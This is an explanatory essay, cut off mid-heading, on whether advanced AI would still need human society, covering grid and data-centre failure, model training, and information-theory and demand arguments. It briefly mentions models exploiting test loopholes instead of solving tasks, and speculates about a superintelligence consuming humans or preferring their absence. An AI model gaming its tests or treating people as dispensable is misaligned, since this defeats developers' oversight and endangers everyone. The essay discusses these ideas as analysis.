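# Whether a world run by advanced AI would still need human society

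## What it would mean for humans to be necessary

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do work that used to require a human mind, such as writing, programming and planning. Several companies are trying to build systems that could do nearly every job a person can do. If they succeed, AI systems might one day do most of the world's work and make most of its decisions. Economists, forecasters and philosophers have started to ask what place people would have in such a world, including whether it would still need human society to run.

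Some argue that people would stay indispensable because AI systems now learn from human writing, serve human customers and run on equipment that human workers build and repair. Others reply that machines could eventually supply all of this themselves. The debate is confusing because people use the word "need" for claims that would take quite different evidence to settle.

One way to make "necessary" precise is to suppose that every human stops taking part in an activity, then work out what happens to its output. This removal test works for a bakery as well as for an AI system. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI research organisation METR, applies it to the whole planet in her newsletter *Planned Obsolescence*. She asks whether AI systems could go on copying themselves indefinitely if "every human being suddenly dropped dead", and she thinks today's systems clearly could not.

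### One data centre with everybody gone

The data centres that train and run AI models are buildings that hold thousands of power-hungry chips in dense racks. Virginia is the largest data-centre market in the world, according to Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom*. If every person on Earth vanished at noon, an AI data centre there would keep running for a while. Electricity would still arrive, pumps would still push coolant past the chips, and a training run that began that morning would continue.

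The trouble starts at the power plants. Una, in *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, answered a reader of the Straight Dope, a question-and-answer column, who wanted to know how long the lights would stay on if most people turned into zombies. Una is the pen name of an engineer who had spent many months in power-plant control rooms and who asked nuclear operators and pipeline experts about the rest. The estimates vary a good deal by type of plant:

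| Plant | Likely running time with no staff | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12 to 18 hours | Critical alarms every one to three hours that an operator has to answer; coal bunkers that may hold only eight hours of fuel |
| Natural gas | 1 to 3 days | Falling pressure in the pipelines |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | Any event that requires an operator's response |
| Hydroelectric | Days to weeks | Equipment failure (the water can last for months) |

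The grid as a whole would fail sooner than its best plants, because one failure can cause another. Una's informed guess was that there would be scattered blackouts within four to six hours and a blackout across most of the United States and Canada within 24. That guess dates from a time when coal supplied about half of American electricity. Gas has since replaced much of that coal, so the grid could last somewhat longer today. According to National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013), fossil-fuelled plants would also run for 24 hours or less without a continuous fuel supply.

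Grids also need constant balancing, because generators have to produce almost exactly as much power as customers draw at every moment. On 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure took out a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia, and data centres drawing about 3,800 megawatts (MW) switched without warning from the grid to their own generators. Operators at PJM, which runs the regional grid, cut generation to match and brought the system back inside its limits within nine minutes, when the standard allows thirty. Automatic controls handle part of this work on any modern grid, but without operators, nobody would be there to disconnect a failing section or restart one that has lost power. Una recalls that in the blackout of August 2003, quick action by operators kept an island of nearly 6,000 MW running in western New York, which was later used to restart the rest.

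The data centre might disconnect from the grid before the grid fails. *Incident Review*, from NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, describes a case from July 2024 in which a faulty line caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Some data centres have controls that count such dips and, typically after three within a minute, switch the site to backup power until somebody reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 MW stayed off the grid for hours. With nobody to reconnect it, such a site would use up its own fuel while the grid still had power.

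Backup batteries power the computers until diesel generators start, and the generators run until their tanks are empty. How long the fuel lasts depends on what the owner paid for. Flexential's *Data center tier comparison chart*, a vendor's guide to the industry's reliability grades, lists 12 hours of fuel for a site of the second-lowest grade. The US electrical code specifies 72 hours at designated critical facilities, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Protecting standby generators for mission critical facilities*, and Latitude Media gives up to 96 hours for data centres. Long reserves are awkward at large sites because they take so much fuel. Enchanted Rock's *Refueling Diesel* gives a figure of 873,600 gallons a day for a 500 MW site, so 96 hours would take about 3.5 million gallons. Enchanted Rock sells a rival kind of backup and has a reason to make diesel look bad, but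 its figure is easy to check because it works out to roughly 73 gallons per megawatt per hour.

The generators might fail before their fuel runs out. National Geographic reported that most emergency generators at places like hospitals and military bases would last no more than one or two days with nobody to check the oil or refill the tank. Data centres tend to have more spare generators than hospitals, so they would probably hold out longer. If the grid lasts Una's one day and diesel adds between 12 and 96 hours, the building shuts down between a day and a half and five days after everyone vanishes, assuming the cooling lasts as long as the power.

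A data centre can usually tolerate a cooling failure for minutes, according to Uptime Institute's *COOLERCHIPS Kickoff meeting* (2023), but the newest AI chips run too hot for air cooling. Dense AI racks now typically use direct-to-chip cooling, in which liquid carries heat away from a metal plate fixed to each processor, according to *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026). In *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers*, Alkharabsheh, Ramakrishnan and Sammakia switched off both coolant pumps in a rack of 14 servers. At full load, the servers with the most powerful chips took 23 seconds to start throttling, or slowing down to avoid overheating. With cooler water in the loop, they took 34 seconds. At a quarter of full load the times were 56 and 82 seconds, and idle chips lasted five to six minutes. These were ordinary server processors from 2017 or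 earlier, rated at up to 160 watts. AI chips now draw several times that, so they may well start throttling sooner.

Davis and Bizo (2023), in *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling*, likewise say that most cold-plate systems can run for only seconds without coolant flow. They note that most data centres have backup batteries for their computers but not for their cooling, and that generators can take up to a minute to start. Owners can close this gap by putting the coolant pumps on batteries too. After that, cooling needs people mainly when the automation fails.

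In August 2023 a voltage sag during a thunderstorm knocked out all five working chillers in a Microsoft data centre in Sydney, and they failed to restart because their pumps never received the signal to run. Only one of the two standby chillers came on. DCD's *Microsoft's slow outage recovery in Sydney due to insufficient staff on site* reports that the night team, as few as three people, was too small to restart the other chillers in time. The decision to shut down two halls of computers came just under three hours after the sag, according to the timeline in Brent Ozar's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023). With the hardware off, the chillers cooled down and began to work again, and staff could bring the computers back. In an empty building the computers would probably have shut down too, chip by chip, but they would have stayed off because no one was there to restart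 them.

A shortage of spare parts would be the last problem to matter. AI training can tolerate the failure of individual machines, as Uptime Institute notes, and software can move work from a broken server to a healthy one, so a site would lose capacity gradually. In this thought experiment, the site would probably lose power first.

These figures depend on the type of grid and on how suddenly people disappear. According to National Geographic, a small automated grid with solar or wind power and batteries could run by itself for days, weeks or possibly even years. Una's answer also changes if people disappear gradually and the operators have time to prepare. They could then split the grid into islands, coal plants would have 45 to 60 days of fuel on hand, and nuclear plants might run for a year or more. A removal test therefore has to specify how suddenly the people leave and what they set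 up beforehand. Cotra points out that AI systems might be capable of running a power plant and still fail the test, because humans had gone on running the plants and nobody had built enough robots.

### Necessary, useful or valued

People are necessary to the data centre in Virginia in the sense that it stops without them. Calling people useful is a weaker claim, that a system does worse without them. After the Sydney outage, Microsoft temporarily raised the night team from three people to seven. The four extra workers were useful because a bigger team can restart chillers faster, but the site had been running without them.

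Being valued is also different from being necessary. Here, a system values people if it keeps them for their own sake, whatever they contribute. Many families keep an old dog this way after it can no longer guard the house. Mine owners, by contrast, have often depended completely on their miners while caring very little what happened to them.

These claims are easy to confuse. Showing that human advice improves an AI system's decisions does not show that the system could not manage without it. Even if machines could manage alone, they would not necessarily get rid of people, because that also depends on what the machines, or whoever controls them, would be trying to achieve.

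### A few people or a whole society

Even a proof that AI systems needed humans would not establish how many they needed. In the interview *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee give numbers that differ by a factor of ten thousand or more. As a milestone short of full independence, Cotra suggests an AI population sustained by a thousand people doing unskilled physical work. They would wear cameras and earpieces, and the AI would tell them what to do. Lee agrees that AI could direct human workers in this way long before robots could replace them, though he hopes people would not put up with it. But he thinks sustaining the AI population would take tens of millions of people.

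His reason is that the work left for people would be too scattered for one small colony to reach. Robots might do 99 per cent of a job and still need a person for the rest, and the jobs are in places like telephone poles, crawl spaces and a particular mine in Chile. Cotra's thousand people are supposed to handle only the odd tasks left over in a far more automated industry, so much of the disagreement is about how good the robots would be.

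Tens of millions of workers would be around one per cent of humanity, or less. A workforce that takes instructions through an earpiece is also not a society, because it has no markets in which people decide what to buy, no scientists who choose their own questions, and no courts or parliaments. Anyone who claims that advanced AI would need human *society* has to show that it would need these things too, and a shortage of manual workers at a mine in Chile does not show that.

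### Three roles people might fill

People might be necessary as a source of information, because AI systems learn about the world largely from what humans write, say and do. They might be necessary for goals and demand, because production has a point only if somebody wants the product. Or they might be necessary for labour, because machines wear out and somebody has to build, supply and mend them.

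The empty data centre is mostly a test of the need for human labour, and only of the most urgent labour, because losing the mines and factories that supply the building would take much longer to have an effect. The loss of demand would show immediately, since requests from human users would stop at noon. The loss of information would not show in the first week, because a trained model is a file of numbers that does not change when people stop supplying training material. Their absence could matter only when someone or something tried to train the next model.

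### How developers make a current model

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training adjusts the parameters until those probabilities are good.

Developers start with an enormous collection of text, trillions of tokens from web pages, books and computer code, most of which people wrote. The model goes through it guessing each next token, and the error to reduce is

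$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token that really came next and $p$ is the probability the model gave it. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the error. One that it thought had a one in a hundred chance adds 4.6. After each batch of text, the training program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the total. Nobody teaches the model grammar or chemistry in this stage, which goes by the name of pretraining. It picks them up because they help it to guess.

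A model fresh from pretraining continues text, which is not the same as being helpful. Given a question, it may produce five more questions, as if it were filling in an exam paper. Developers therefore train it further on demonstrations, examples of good answers that people have written. Then come ratings. People see two answers to the same request and choose the better one, and from many such choices a second model learns to give each answer a score $r$. A common method assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

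$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

so equal scores mean a coin toss and a lead of two points means about 88 per cent. The language model then writes many answers, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. This is reinforcement learning, which means learning from reward after trying things out.

Reinforcement learning can also work without human raters when a computer can check the result. The model attempts a mathematics problem with a known answer, or writes a program that has to pass a set of tests. It may try the same task dozens of times. Software marks each attempt right or wrong, and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. The model can find methods this way that no human demonstrated.

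In 2026 people still take part in all of these stages, but to very different degrees. Most of the people who wrote the pretraining text did so years ago, without knowing it would train AI, and developers now add synthetic data, which is text produced by other AI systems. Companies pay contractors, including programmers, doctors and lawyers, for demonstrations and ratings, but AI systems also write and grade some of these. People choose the kinds of problem for the automatic checks, build the software environments in which the model practises and write many of the tests, often with a model's help. If a test has a loophole, the model may learn to exploit it instead of solving the problem, so engineers have to notice and fix the loophole. People also decide which models to train and when to release them. Cotra observes that AI companies are already trying to automate as much of their own research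 and development as they can.

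## The argument that humans are the main source of useful information

People still write, rate or check much of what AI systems learn from, which may suggest that AI will always need people for information. An opinion piece in Mind Matters (2020), an outlet that covers natural and artificial intelligence, made a strong version of this argument. It called information the fuel of AI and claimed that only human minds can create it, because computers are "fundamentally incapable" of doing so.

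This claim is hard to believe as it stands, because a thermometer wired to a computer records a new fact about the weather every minute with nobody in the room. In Data Leverage's *Each Instance of "AI Utility" Stems from Some Human Act(s)*, Nick Vincent makes the more careful claim that whenever AI is useful to somebody, at least some of the usefulness comes from an earlier human act of recording information. This is probably true even of the thermometer, since somebody had to design it and choose a scale. But Anders Celsius died in 1744 and his temperature scale still works, so past contributions do not settle the removal test, which is about what would happen from now on.

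A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person at nearly everything, would need a reason to keep collecting information from people. Tom Dekan offers one in the forum post *AI Needs Us? Information Theory and Humans as data*.

### Dekan's argument

Put as numbered steps, it goes like this:

1. A superintelligence wants to learn as much as it can. It has already achieved most of its other aims, and knowledge gives it more power than destruction would.
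2. People and their societies are too complex to compress. The shortest complete description of a human life might be as long as the life itself.
3. No shortcut predicts what people will do.
4. Any model of humanity therefore leaves something out, and the AI can learn the rest only by observing real people.
5. Destroying humanity would put an end to those observations.
6. So a superintelligence would preserve humanity.

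For step 4, Dekan uses the old comparison between a map and a territory. A map that shows every street and building is still a simplified version of the city. In the same way, he thinks, an AI's model of humans could never hold everything there is to know about them.

The argument concludes that humans would be kept, but its steps concern only whether humans are useful to study, and none of them shows that an AI would need humans. On Dekan's account, an AI that lost humanity would know less than it might have, but whether its power plants and data centres kept running would depend on other things.

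Elon Musk reached the same conclusion with a simpler argument. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk promises his ChatGPT rival "unlikely to annihilate humans"*, he said in an April 2023 interview that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would probably spare humans "because we are an interesting part of the universe". He repeated the idea that July while promoting his AI company xAI, saying that "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" and that all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system together are probably less interesting than people (Fortune, 2023). Musk's argument depends on the AI finding humans interesting, and Dekan adds a reason why it would never finish studying them.

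### Three ways of being hard to predict

Dekan draws on three ideas from mathematics and physics. He treats them as more or less the same, but they differ in ways that matter for his argument.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of digits is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it:

$$K(x) = \min \{\, |p| : U(p) = x \,\}$$

Here $x$ is the string, $U$ is a fixed computer, and $|p|$ is the length of the program $p$ in bits. A million digits of 010101... have very low complexity, because a program only has to print "01" half a million times. A million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list, because there are too few short programs to produce most long strings. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be shortened by more than ten bits.

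Human behaviour falls in between. An ordinary file-compression program shrinks English text to less than half its size, and language models can do much better, because well-predicted tokens take less space to store. Dekan could reply that a record of every atom in a person's body would be much harder to compress. That is probably true, but it is also true of ordinary objects such as a sack of potatoes.

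Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if nobody can find its outcome faster than by running it step by step. The motion of a single planet around a star is reducible, because a formula gives its position a thousand years ahead without any calculation of the years in between. Some cellular automata seem to be irreducible. Each of these automata is a row of black and white cells in which a simple rule sets each cell's next colour from its own colour and its neighbours'. The rule may fit on one line, so the pattern has low Kolmogorov complexity, but nobody knows a quick way to work out the pattern after a billion steps.

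Human society may well be irreducible too, but irreducibility only rules out shortcuts. An AI with the rules, the starting state and enough computing power could run a copy of the process and would not need the original. Dekan replies, following the novelist Iain M. Banks, that a simulation accurate enough to predict people would have to contain conscious beings, so switching it off would amount to killing them. That would stop an AI with moral scruples, but such an AI would presumably also object to killing the real humans. Its scruples would then explain why humans survive, without any argument from information theory.

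His other answer is that the AI could never get the starting state exactly right. This is where the third idea comes in. A system has *sensitivity to initial conditions* if tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. In a chaotic system the growth is typically exponential, so that an initial error $\epsilon$ becomes roughly

$$\epsilon \, e^{\Lambda T}$$

after a time $T$, where $\Lambda$ measures how quickly neighbouring paths separate. Better measurement then helps surprisingly little. Givental (2026), in *Indeterminism and classical mechanics*, imagines an asteroid whose position is uncertain by 1,000 kilometres, and supposes that the error grows to the distance between the Earth and the Sun within ten years. If the initial error were only $10^{-35}$ metres, far smaller than anything an instrument could detect, the forecast would still fail in under a century.

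### The billiard table

Dekan illustrates chaos mainly with a game of billiards. He says that predicting the ninth collision requires accounting for the gravity of a person standing next to the table, and that predicting the 56th requires accounting for every particle in the universe, including an electron ten billion light years away. He credits both figures to the physicist Michael Berry.

Berry's paper is "Regular and Irregular Motion" (1978). The same pair of numbers appears in Nassim Nicholas Taleb's *The Black Swan*, in a passage quoted in Callahan's *The billiard ball example* (2007). However, most other accounts of Berry's calculation have the electron disturbing a gas or a fluid. Givental describes the example as colliding hard spheres in a fluid. Palmer's *Superdeterminism Without Conspiracy* (2023) gets about 50 collisions for air molecules, and *One flight over the quantum chromodynamics.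 Part Two* (2018) gives the same number for a vessel of gas. Gizmodo's *The physical limit of trick shots in billiards* reports about 60 collisions for the electron's effect on a set of molecules, and six or seven for the bystanders' effect on a billiard ball. Dekan's 56 therefore probably refers to molecules, though *A Deterministic Model of Free Will* (2025) poses Berry's electron question in terms of billiard balls and gives an answer of around 50.

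The figure for the bystander is easy to check. Palmer's formula for the uncertainty in a direction after $M$ collisions is

$$\Delta\theta_M \approx \left(\frac{l}{R}\right)^M \Delta\theta_1$$

where $l$ is the typical distance between collisions, $R$ is the radius of a ball and $\Delta\theta_1$ is the uncertainty at the start, in radians. Suppose a 68-kilogram person stands a metre from a ball that is rolling at a metre per second. In one second, the person's gravity pulls the ball aside by about two billionths of a metre. Dividing by the ball's radius of 2.85 centimetres gives a starting error of about $8 \times 10^{-8}$. If the balls are a metre apart, each collision multiplies the error by about 35, and the direction is lost after about five collisions. If they are 30 centimetres apart, the error starts smaller and grows about tenfold each time, and the number is more like eight. So six,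 seven and nine are all reasonable figures, depending on how the balls are spread out.

A simulation by the physics writer Rhett Allain seems to contradict this. In *Can Your Gravitational Pull Affect Your Game of Pool?*, he set up a chain of nine balls on a frictionless table and placed a spherical 68-kilogram person four centimetres from the cue ball. The last ball moved by about 0.019 millimetres and still got hit. With a person ten times as heavy, it moved by 0.17 millimetres. Allain wondered whether Berry had been wrong, but acknowledged that his arrangement of the balls might be unusually insensitive to small errors. The cue ball started only 20 centimetres from its first target, which left little room for an error to grow. If each further collision multiplied the 0.019-millimetre error by four, six more would make it larger than the radius of a ball.

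No real ball gets near 56 collisions, because friction, Givental notes, would stop it before it had bounced 30 times. He simulated a point-sized ball bouncing without friction around a square table four metres wide with a round obstacle in the middle, then repeated the simulation with the obstacle's radius increased by $10^{-35}$ metres. The two paths separated visibly between the 29th and 30th bounces off the obstacle.

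Dekan is therefore right that some simple physical systems cannot be predicted, however clever the predictor. Air is one of them. Givental estimates that the path of a single air molecule loses its meaning after about a hundred-millionth of a second. But engineers can still predict the pressure in a tyre, because pressure depends on the average behaviour of a huge number of molecules. *Science of Chaos or Chaos in Science?* explains that when we cannot follow individual trajectories, we can study probability distributions instead. Nobody can predict a list of 1,000 coin tosses, but the number of heads will almost always fall between 450 and 550.

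A bottle of air therefore satisfies steps 2 and 3 at least as well as humanity does. If being impossible to compress or predict were enough to make something worth keeping, a superintelligence would have to keep every bottle of air too. The argument needs another reason why people are worth observing.

### What a signal is worth

Economists and decision theorists measure the usefulness of information by what it does for a choice. The *value of information* is the gain in expected payoff from deciding after seeing a signal rather than before:

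$$V = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}(u \mid a, s)\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}(u \mid a)$$

Here $s$ is the signal, $a$ is the action and $u$ is the payoff. The first term is a decision maker's average payoff if she sees the signal and then picks the best action. The second is her average payoff if she has to pick now.

Suppose one of two doors has a prize worth 10 behind it and the other has nothing. Each door is equally likely to have the prize, so choosing blindly is worth 5 on average.

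| Signal | Length in bits | Expected payoff | Value of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| A hint that is right 80% of the time | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| An unrelated coin toss | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| A million unrelated coin tosses | 1,000,000 | 5 | 0 |

The million tosses are by far the most complex signal in the table, but they are worthless because they have nothing to do with the doors. Even a signal that does bear on the answer can be worthless. Suppose the left door is correct nine times out of ten. If the 80 per cent hint points to the right door, the left door still has a 69 per cent chance of being correct, so the decision maker picks the left door whichever door the hint points to.

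A *useful signal* is information that improves a system's predictions or decisions. Dekan's second and third steps establish, at most, that humans emit a great deal of information. To show that this information is a useful signal, he has to name some decisions the AI would make better by watching people.

He comes closest when he considers whether the AI could manage with a rough model of humanity. He concedes that this would work for routine tasks, and gives the example of a decent model of the global economy. But he says a small human innovation or cultural shift might throw the model off. He responds similarly to the suggestion that the AI could rely on statistical averages, arguing that complex systems often have rare events that matter more than all the ordinary ones.

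A hypothetical calculation supports this argument. An AI relies on a rough model that gives the right answer in 999 decisions out of 1,000, and each right answer is worth 10. In the remaining case, an unforeseen human invention causes a loss of 100,000. If watching people closely would let the AI avoid half of those losses, the watching would be worth an average of 50 per decision, five times as much as an ordinary right answer.

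But human inventions and cultural shifts can only surprise the AI and upset its plans if humans exist. Farmers study locusts because locusts can ruin them, but most farmers would prefer to have no locusts. Similarly, rare and damaging surprises give an AI a reason to watch the people who exist, but perhaps also a reason to prefer that there were none.

If people occasionally surprised the AI with a valuable idea it had missed, however, removing them would be a real loss. This would protect people only if the AI could not find such ideas by itself with fewer resources. Dekan's argument from complexity does not show that, because a process can be impossible to predict and still produce nothing that a superintelligence wants.

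### Learning for its own sake

Dekan could object that his AI wants knowledge for its own sake, not as a guide to other decisions. Whether people would be its best source then depends on how it measures knowledge. If it counted every bit it had failed to predict, no source would be better than television static. If it valued patterns instead, people would be a much better subject than static. But patterns make a thing compressible, which conflicts with step 2, the claim that people cannot be compressed.

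One version of the argument avoids this problem. People keep producing new patterns, such as languages, tunes and theorems, that are hard to predict but easy to learn once they exist. For that reason, a curious AI might well prefer humanity to a bottle of air.

One commenter on Dekan's post doubted that an AI's curiosity would protect anyone. The commenter wrote that the only way to learn more digits of pi is to compute them. By Dekan's reasoning, an AI that wanted to learn as much as possible would therefore build ever larger computers to do this, and it could use the atoms in human bodies to build them. Dekan replied that an AI must value learning about increasingly complex things to become superintelligent, so it would rather study humanity than pi.

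This reply is partly right, because a short program can print the digits of pi, so their Kolmogorov complexity is low. But by the same measure, static is more complex than either. It is also unclear why an AI would need a preference for complexity to become superintelligent. A model trained to solve hard problems might become curious about complicated things, or it might care only about solving problems.

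Another commenter raised what is probably the more serious objection. Before there was life, the universe contained only rocks and other astronomical objects. Humanity is more interesting than those, but nobody designed it to be interesting. An AI that wanted something fascinating to study could design it, and the result would almost certainly be more interesting than anything that just happened to exist. Humanity would then be the less interesting option, as rocks are now. The same objection undermines Musk's comparison with the planets, because a superintelligence would not have to choose between people and asteroids. Its creations could also still surprise it, since the designer of a cellular automaton can write a very simple rule and have no quick way to find out what it will produce.

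A third commenter suggested that a superintelligence might expect to meet other AIs in space, along with the civilisations that built them, and want to predict how they would behave. Humanity is the only known example of a species that builds AI. An artificial society could not easily replace it as evidence, because such a society would reflect its designer's untested guesses about how AI-building species behave. Information about humans would therefore have some value for the superintelligence's decisions, but only if it took the possibility of such a meeting seriously.

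Even a lasting interest in humans would not guarantee that an AI treated them well. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, a reply to Musk, points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies rarely fare well as a result. *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful* adds that a curious AI might want to learn the effects of different methods of torture. It also argues that instilling maximal curiosity in an AI would be about as hard as instilling good values, so developers would gain nothing by aiming for curiosity instead.

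### Why an AI would still have to look at the world

Despite these objections, Dekan is still right that an AI cannot learn everything by thinking. A theorem called the *data processing inequality* states this precisely.

The theorem uses *mutual information*, written $I(X;Y)$, which is the number of bits by which seeing $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$ on average. Suppose that $X$ is some fact about the world, $Y$ is an observation of it, and $Z$ is anything that a system works out from $Y$ without looking at $X$ again. Then

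$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

so no amount of processing can add information about the world that the observation did not contain.

For example, suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, and a witness who is right 90 per cent of the time reports how it landed. The report carries about 0.53 bits of information about the toss. A detective can transcribe the report, summarise it or think about it, but none of this will tell her more about the toss. For that she needs new evidence, such as a second witness. If the second witness is equally reliable and makes mistakes independently of the first, the two reports together carry about 0.74 bits.

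However long a superintelligence studied the text that people had written up to a certain day, it could not recover a conversation that left no trace in that text. It would need new observations to keep up with a changing world.

But the inequality does not require those observations to come from humans. A thermometer, a telescope or a robot running a chemistry experiment can also provide new ones. Human writing is not a particularly good source of facts about most of the world. Suppose $X$ is the weather on a given day, $Y$ is a diarist's impression of it, and $Z$ is the report in the diary. The diary cannot hold more information about the weather than its author noticed, whereas an AI with its own instruments could measure the weather directly.

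The inequality also doesn't prevent a system from getting better by thinking. The rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, so working it out adds no information in this technical sense, but it is still very useful to a player. Experiments on training without human data can help determine how far an AI could get on thinking and machine-made measurements.

Humans are hard to replace as a source of facts about humans. Instruments might detect whether a patient's pain has gone or whether a joke is funny, but only by observing the patient or the audience, because every observation of a person's state of mind requires that person.

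The commenters and Dekan disagreed about how long this need would last. The commenter who mentioned other civilisations agreed that an AI would need some real humans at first, to adjust its simulations until they matched how people actually behave. After that, the commenter argued, the AI would have no further use for the people, and it could turn off the simulations too once it had enough data. Dekan doubted that the simulations could ever match, because humanity is too complex to simulate perfectly without the original. Another comment suggested that an AI might keep real people to check its simulations against, perhaps on thousands of planets with fake skies, as in the film *The Truman Show*.

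Dekan's argument is the stronger one as long as people keep changing. A model that fitted the people of 1926 would fit those of 2026 badly, so an AI that wanted to know about living people would have to keep checking its model against them. But the argument works only for an AI that already cares what living people are like, because if no people were left, there would be no new facts about them to get wrong. A superintelligence that wants to cure headaches has to find out who still has them, but one that wants only to map the galaxy doesn't need that information.

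## The argument that only humans supply goals and demand

Some writers argue that even if machines did nearly all the work and hardly anyone had a job, production would still depend on people as customers and as a source of goals, because machines have no wants of their own. On this view, an AI could map the galaxy without information about living people, but somebody would first have to want a map.

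### Customers for machines that want nothing

"The Autofac Era" is a scenario built on this idea. It is named after a 1955 short story by Philip K. Dick in which self-replicating factories endlessly supply consumer goods. "The Autofac Era" predicts that AI will automate almost all mental work within about three years, and almost all physical work a year or two after that. People would only direct the work, and many successful companies would consist of one to three humans and their machines. Total output would probably double every one to three years.

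According to this argument, AI would remain a tool however capable it became. A tool has no preference between running and being switched off, so an economy of tools makes sense only if there are people who want things. Governments would have to keep those people supplied with money by investing in private companies and paying everyone a regular income from the returns. Without a large base of consumers, the economy would collapse and there would be no money left to pay for AI. People who lived on these payments would be rich by today's standards, though many would feel poor next to the trillionaires.

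The scenario depends on a forecast about whether AI will have its own motivation. The author uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for an AI with an internal source of motivation, and sees about a 70 per cent chance that developers will fail to build one within five years. Building one would end the era, because an AGI might not care what people want. The author guesses that the era will last five to ten years before this happens, so even on this account human consumers are indispensable only for a while.

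The argument combines the claim that firms need consumers' money to stay in business with the claim that the work needs somebody's desires to give it a purpose. These claims should be considered separately, because firms run by machines might get their money from one another.

### The last job

Aybars Tuncdogan and Oguz Acar of King's Business School in London give people a narrower role in *AI Promises Humanity One Last Job. Helping AI Help Humanity*, a GPT-4-era opinion essay in Scientific American. They expect AI to eventually replace every occupation, including surgeons, builders and psychologists. The last to go would be the "human feedback provider", who helps AI understand precisely what people want and when they want it.

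One of the paper's examples is salt. An AI would work out how much to put in each bite of every meal, and whether to spread it evenly or vary it over time, to make the person eating as healthy and happy as possible. Nobody knows the right answer for a particular person, so the AI would have to run experiments on people, possibly in simulated worlds.

Tuncdogan and Acar write that no job can survive once a computer understands people completely, so the job of feedback provider would also end. They seem to think of a person's wants as facts that already exist and that enough experiments would uncover. On that view, a feedback provider would have no work left once all those facts were known.

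### Goals that take shape along the way

For some tasks there may be nothing there to uncover. Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026), in *The Boundaries of Automation*, argue that people often find out what they want only by working on it, and that this gives them a lasting part to play however good AI becomes. They distinguish three reasons for human participation:

| Why people take part | Example | What would end it |
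|---|---|---|
| They can do something that AI cannot | Tasting a new food product | AI that can do it too, or can get the same result another way |
| Taking part has value in itself, or somebody has to answer for the result | A student working through a proof; a doctor approving a treatment | People ceasing to care about taking part |
| The goal becomes definite only as they take part | Choosing a picture | The goal becoming settled |

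Fourati and colleagues base most of their case on goals that are still taking shape. Such a goal, they argue, needs human involvement even if AI is better at everything and the human would rather be doing something else. They don't want to rely on human abilities, because AI may match or bypass them. They think people may well go on valuing participation, but that depends on people's attitudes.

Their word for whatever determines success in a task is its *target*. *Target emergence* is the claim that in some tasks the target becomes definite only through human involvement. Suppose a woman asks an AI for an image of a modern coffee shop. If she then asks for a brighter image, she changes the picture. If she asks for several rough versions first, she changes the procedure. But after looking at them she may realise that she wants a warm, quiet neighbourhood café instead, and this changes what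 counts as a good picture. In symbols,

$$G_{t+1} = \Phi_G(\mathcal{H}_t)$$

where $G_{t+1}$ is the target in the next round, $\mathcal{H}_t$ is the whole history of drafts, comments and judgements so far, and $\Phi_G$ is whatever process turns that history into a new target. An ordinary optimiser keeps $G$ fixed and improves the drafts. Here the drafts also change $G$, so the woman's first request may not contain enough information to work out what she will want at the end.

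Sometimes the conversation only helps a person find words for what she already had in mind. Fourati and colleagues accept that an AI that was better at guessing what she had in mind could then make the conversation unnecessary. Their argument depends on cases in which the conversation makes a vague aim specific or replaces it with a different one.

There is good reason to think such cases exist. Psychologists have known for decades that people's preferences depend on the options available. In the compromise effect, adding a third option makes the middle one more attractive, so a shopper who preferred a cheap camera to a mid-priced one may switch when an expensive one is added. Fourati and colleagues suggest testing for a similar effect with AI by checking whether people who start with similar goals end up with different ones after seeing different series of drafts. They do not report having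 run this test.

An obvious objection is that a very good AI could predict where the conversation would lead and produce the neighbourhood café straight away. Fourati and colleagues reply that the woman might reject it, because she would not yet have seen the pictures that would have changed her mind. If the AI added an explanation that won her over, it would have achieved the same result as the conversation, only faster. They also point out that small prediction errors add up. An AI that predicted each round with 95 per cent accuracy would have about a 36 per cent chance of getting all of 20 rounds right. But many different conversations could end at the same café, and the AI would only have to find one that worked.

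By this point the woman only hears a good argument and agrees to it. Fourati and colleagues warn of *target collapse*, in which an AI steers many different users towards the same few goals. A person may therefore be needed to settle a goal and still have little influence over what it is.

### Whose goals need people

Fourati and colleagues limit their argument to *human-driven targets*, which are based on a person's own continuing judgement. They are probably right about these targets, perhaps by definition, since nobody can settle what a person wants without that person. But this doesn't show that a machine economy would have to serve human wants.

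If all humans vanished, the picture of the café would stay unfinished, but nobody would be left to want it. A steel mill that made beams to a written standard would need no further human judgement, because its target was already set. Fourati and colleagues agree that tasks with clear targets, such as transcribing speech or converting units, need little or no human involvement, but they don't consider an economy made up entirely of such tasks.

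The equation also doesn't require the judge to be human. An AI that compared its own drafts and revised its standards after seeing them would fit it just as well. A factory that took orders from this AI would make the same products whether or not the AI really wanted anything.

The salt example has the same gap. An AI needs to know how people like their food only if it is trying to feed them. Of the three arguments, only the Autofac scenario gives a reason why machines would have to serve people, which is that nothing else wants anything. The remaining question is whether an economy could keep going without a final customer.

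### A steel firm and a robot firm

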